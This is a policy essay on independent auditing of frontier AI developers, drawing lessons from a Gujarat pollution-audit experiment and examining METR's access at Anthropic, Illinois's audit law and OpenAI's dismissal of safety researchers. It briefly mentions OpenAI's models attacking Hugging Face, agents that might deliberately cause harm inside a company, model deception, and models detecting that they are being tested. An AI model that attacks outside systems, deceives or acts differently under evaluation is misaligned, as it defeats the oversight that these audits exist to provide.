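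Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, or at least $200 million a year on average. That annual figure is about 40 times what METR wanted for each of its main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust the models.

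Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models attacked in July. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, but an evaluator that uses a company's offices, equipment and free tokens is harder to call operationally independent.

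Public documents are less clear about who pays for Apollo Research's work. OpenAI reported Apollo's brief tests of GPT-6 Astra in its own system card.

### What METR could publish

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. METR tested internal models, read the models' written reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence about the companies' control over their AI agents. It examined whether agents could deliberately cause harm inside a company, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then approve non-public evidence for publication.

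The arrangement that began in October gives METR more freedom. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

The terms of the assessment published in November were broader. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

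Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, since the assessment was about how AI speeds up research. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Another expert might well reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, but the redactions prevent anyone outside the two organizations from examining it.

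METR's disclosures are still useful, because readers at least know that important evidence is missing. Northpointe's customers had no list of what the company left out of its studies. A government could go further by having its own staff read the full version in confidence.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

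Few people believed the audits. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants were under new rules, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

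Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

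Late in the second year, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of plants under both systems. The table uses the study's estimates to show how often auditors and engineers found pollution within the legal limit:

| Rules | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% |
| New | 67% | 62% |

The gap between the two columns, which measures false reports of compliance, fell from about 29 percentage points to 5.

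The readings for airborne particles show how auditors had cheated. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings exceeded it. About 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. An auditor inventing a number has good reason to choose one just inside the limit, because it keeps the client out of trouble without looking suspiciously low. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the auditors' readings were still in that range, compared with 14 percent of the engineers', so some false reporting continued.

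Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems, the improvement remained. The same firms reported more truthfully when their client could no longer choose or pay them, so the new rules had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so this is a modest improvement. Most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10 percent of the plants.

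The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A nonrandomized comparison suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The new rules did not get more plants to submit audits. About 30 percent submitted none in a given year under either system, although the law allowed the regulator to close them. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

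### What carries over to AI

Of the problems seen in other kinds of audits, conflict of interest applies most directly to frontier AI. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for fees or access is in a similar position to Gujarat's auditors, or to the firms that audit hiring software in New York City.

The findings from Gujarat also weaken the case for relying on accreditation. Gujarat certified its auditors, limited how long they could serve a client and threatened to remove dishonest ones, but they still filed false reports. Some people want a public body to approve AI evaluators, which could keep out incompetent ones and require common methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare.

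Re-checking an evaluator's results would be harder for AI than for pollution in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator would need the same version of the model and the same surrounding software. Solaiman has said that reproducing a test may also require the model's weights, the numbers that a company sets in training and usually keeps secret. Even then, both teams could get the same result from the wrong test. Nobody has established how much deception by a model is too much, whereas Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant.

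The small number of AI companies also makes re-checks a weaker deterrent. Suppose an auditor in Gujarat faked the readings at 15 plants, the most one team could audit in a year, and each plant had a 20 percent chance of a re-check. The auditor would have less than a 4 percent chance (0.8^15) of escaping every re-check. At the same re-check rate, an evaluator that faked its only report of the year, on one AI company, would have an 80 percent chance of escaping. A government would have to re-check nearly every report to get the same deterrent effect.

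Random assignment would also work less well for frontier AI than it did in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organizations can evaluate frontier models, so the same evaluators would repeatedly assess the same companies. A developer also risks more by giving access to an evaluator it did not choose, because its training methods are worth far more to a competitor than a textile plant's dust readings are. A public body could address this by letting companies object to an evaluator for stated reasons, such as work for a rival, but not choose the replacement.

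Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. An AI developer with advance notice of an evaluation can prepare too. Unannounced visits helped expose false readings in Gujarat, but unannounced evaluations can't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested.

### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. Its audit requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same computing power, so a very capable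 model could fall below the threshold.

The Illinois law applies to companies based outside the state if people in Illinois can use their models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, including whether the developer follows it, but doesn't decide whether a model is safe. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. A developer that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises frequent, demanding tests. Still, the audits would improve on the laws in California and New York, which require frameworks but have no clear way to verify that developers follow them.

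Under Illinois's frontier AI law, developers choose their own auditors. A developer must "annually retain" an independent third party (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), and presumably pay it. The law requires auditors to be competent and to have no conflict of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but as in New York City, an auditor can still hope to be rehired the next year.

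Of the four changes that worked in Gujarat, Illinois seems to have adopted none, and METR's work at Anthropic includes only part of one:

| Change in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | No, Anthropic chose METR | No, the developer chooses |
| A central pool pays a fixed fee | Partly: donors pay METR, but companies supply free tokens | No |
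| A second team repeats some of the work | None announced | No known requirement |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No | No known requirement |

According to Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology, a summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them. If these officials get only the redacted version, they will be no better placed to judge it than the public was to judge METR's assessment of Anthropic. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

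Illinois has one advantage over New York City's consumer agency because it will receive few audits. One or two specialists could read every one closely, if the state hires them.

### Evaluators placed inside companies

A yearly audit can miss most of what happens between visits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit justifies, from the lowest, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to the highest, continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The scale would stop a developer from presenting a short test as equal to a long investigation, but someone would still have to verify that an audit met its stated level.

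In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

An evaluator inside an AI company could find problems that a test of the finished model cannot reveal. Hester and Labrecque found the mistakes in the US federal prison tool by reading the developers' code and data. Similarly, the evaluator could notice a badly built test or an ignored warning before the company publishes its results.

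Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But a bank examiner works for a regulator that can demand records and order changes, and the bank can't send the examiner away. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check. The first objection is correct, and the second is fair, since six people can follow only a small part of Anthropic's work. Their work can still be useful, because they can publish conclusions that Anthropic may dislike.

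*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a federal law that could make some of this compulsory. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government slow development at the frontier by limiting how quickly AI systems can improve themselves. For example, companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

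David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry or its leading companies have shaped regulation to serve their own interests. For example, established companies might support costly rules that new competitors can't afford to follow.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the company is winning the AI race and notes that it is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help it keep its lead. But Karpf worries about leaving the industry to police itself, which is a reason to strengthen public authority rather than drop the rules.

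The charge is less convincing because the plan would restrict Anthropic too, and because Anthropic's rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September proposal. Neither fact disproves it, since leading companies could all benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. Much depends on details Amodei's outline leaves open, such as whether small developers would be exempt and who would choose the evaluators.

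Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including their funding, access and independence. Its experience with METR will be useful. But if lawmakers mostly copy the proposal, the company will have written the rules for its own evaluators, which would strengthen Sacks's charge.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A week before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a dispute at OpenAI showed that this kind of access can be fragile. On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had earlier given METR access after the fact to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR published its report in late August.

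According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information." It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told that he had been fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody had explained what he had done wrong. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

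Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and companies will admit fewer evaluators if employees ignore the agreed limits. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished an employee for helping an evaluator it had invited.

The dispute could do harm even if OpenAI's account is correct. An evaluator needs employees to explain how systems work and to point out documents it wouldn't know to request. Employees who have heard that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR may say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

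A written agreement could reduce this risk by listing what employees may share and naming someone outside the company to settle disputes. Illinois's law offers some related protection by requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and letting employees use the attorney general's hotline. These provisions help employees who want to report a danger, but it is less clear that they would help those whose employer objects to an ordinary conversation with an evaluator.

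### Predictions for outside evaluation

Developers will probably keep the right to choose their evaluators. Paying auditors from a central pool worked in Gujarat, but New York City and Illinois left the choice to the companies. This prediction will be wrong if, by the end of 2028, Congress or a US state passes a law under which a public body assigns evaluators to frontier developers.

The first Illinois audits will probably be favorable, with at least three-quarters of the summaries published in 2028 reporting no serious breach of the developer's framework. Developers write their own frameworks and may well follow them, so such results would not prove that the auditors were lenient. The state could check for leniency by having a second auditor repeat part of the work.

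Redactions will probably also remain common. This prediction will be wrong if most of the reports that evaluators working inside frontier companies publish by the end of 2027 do not rely on important redacted evidence.

A less certain prediction is that, by the end of 2028, at least one frontier developer will publicly end or narrow an evaluator's access after a disagreement. Companies that have advertised their openness will want to avoid the embarrassment, and could instead restrict access quietly by answering requests more slowly or moving sensitive work to a team that the evaluator doesn't visit.

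### What a government still has to do

A government that relies on outside evaluators still has to decide what they should assess. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered how much AI speeds up research, not whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. An Illinois audit will cover whether a developer keeps its promises. Before an evaluation begins, officials need to specify the risk, the version of the model, the access required and the result that would cause concern. Nobody did the equivalent for Yolo County's two studies, and the county could not compare them.

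The government should also choose the evaluator. It could charge developers a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign evaluators from a list of qualified organizations. Evaluators would then not have to please developers to get another contract. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the government might have to pay to train more.

Checking an audit takes fewer people than doing one, but the reviewers need access to the full report and the records behind it. Gujarat's regulator assumed the audits were unreliable and reviewed most of them only as a formality, so an honest report might have received no more attention than a false one. A government office with two or three specialists could read every audit of a frontier developer, question the evaluator and ask another team to repeat the most important tests.

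Finally, the government must be able to act on what the evaluators find. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution the most, and their operators knew the regulator could cut off the electricity. For frontier AI, the equivalent might be the power to delay a model's release until the developer fixes a problem. Before a developer has a finished model it is eager to release, the government should decide which findings would justify a delay.
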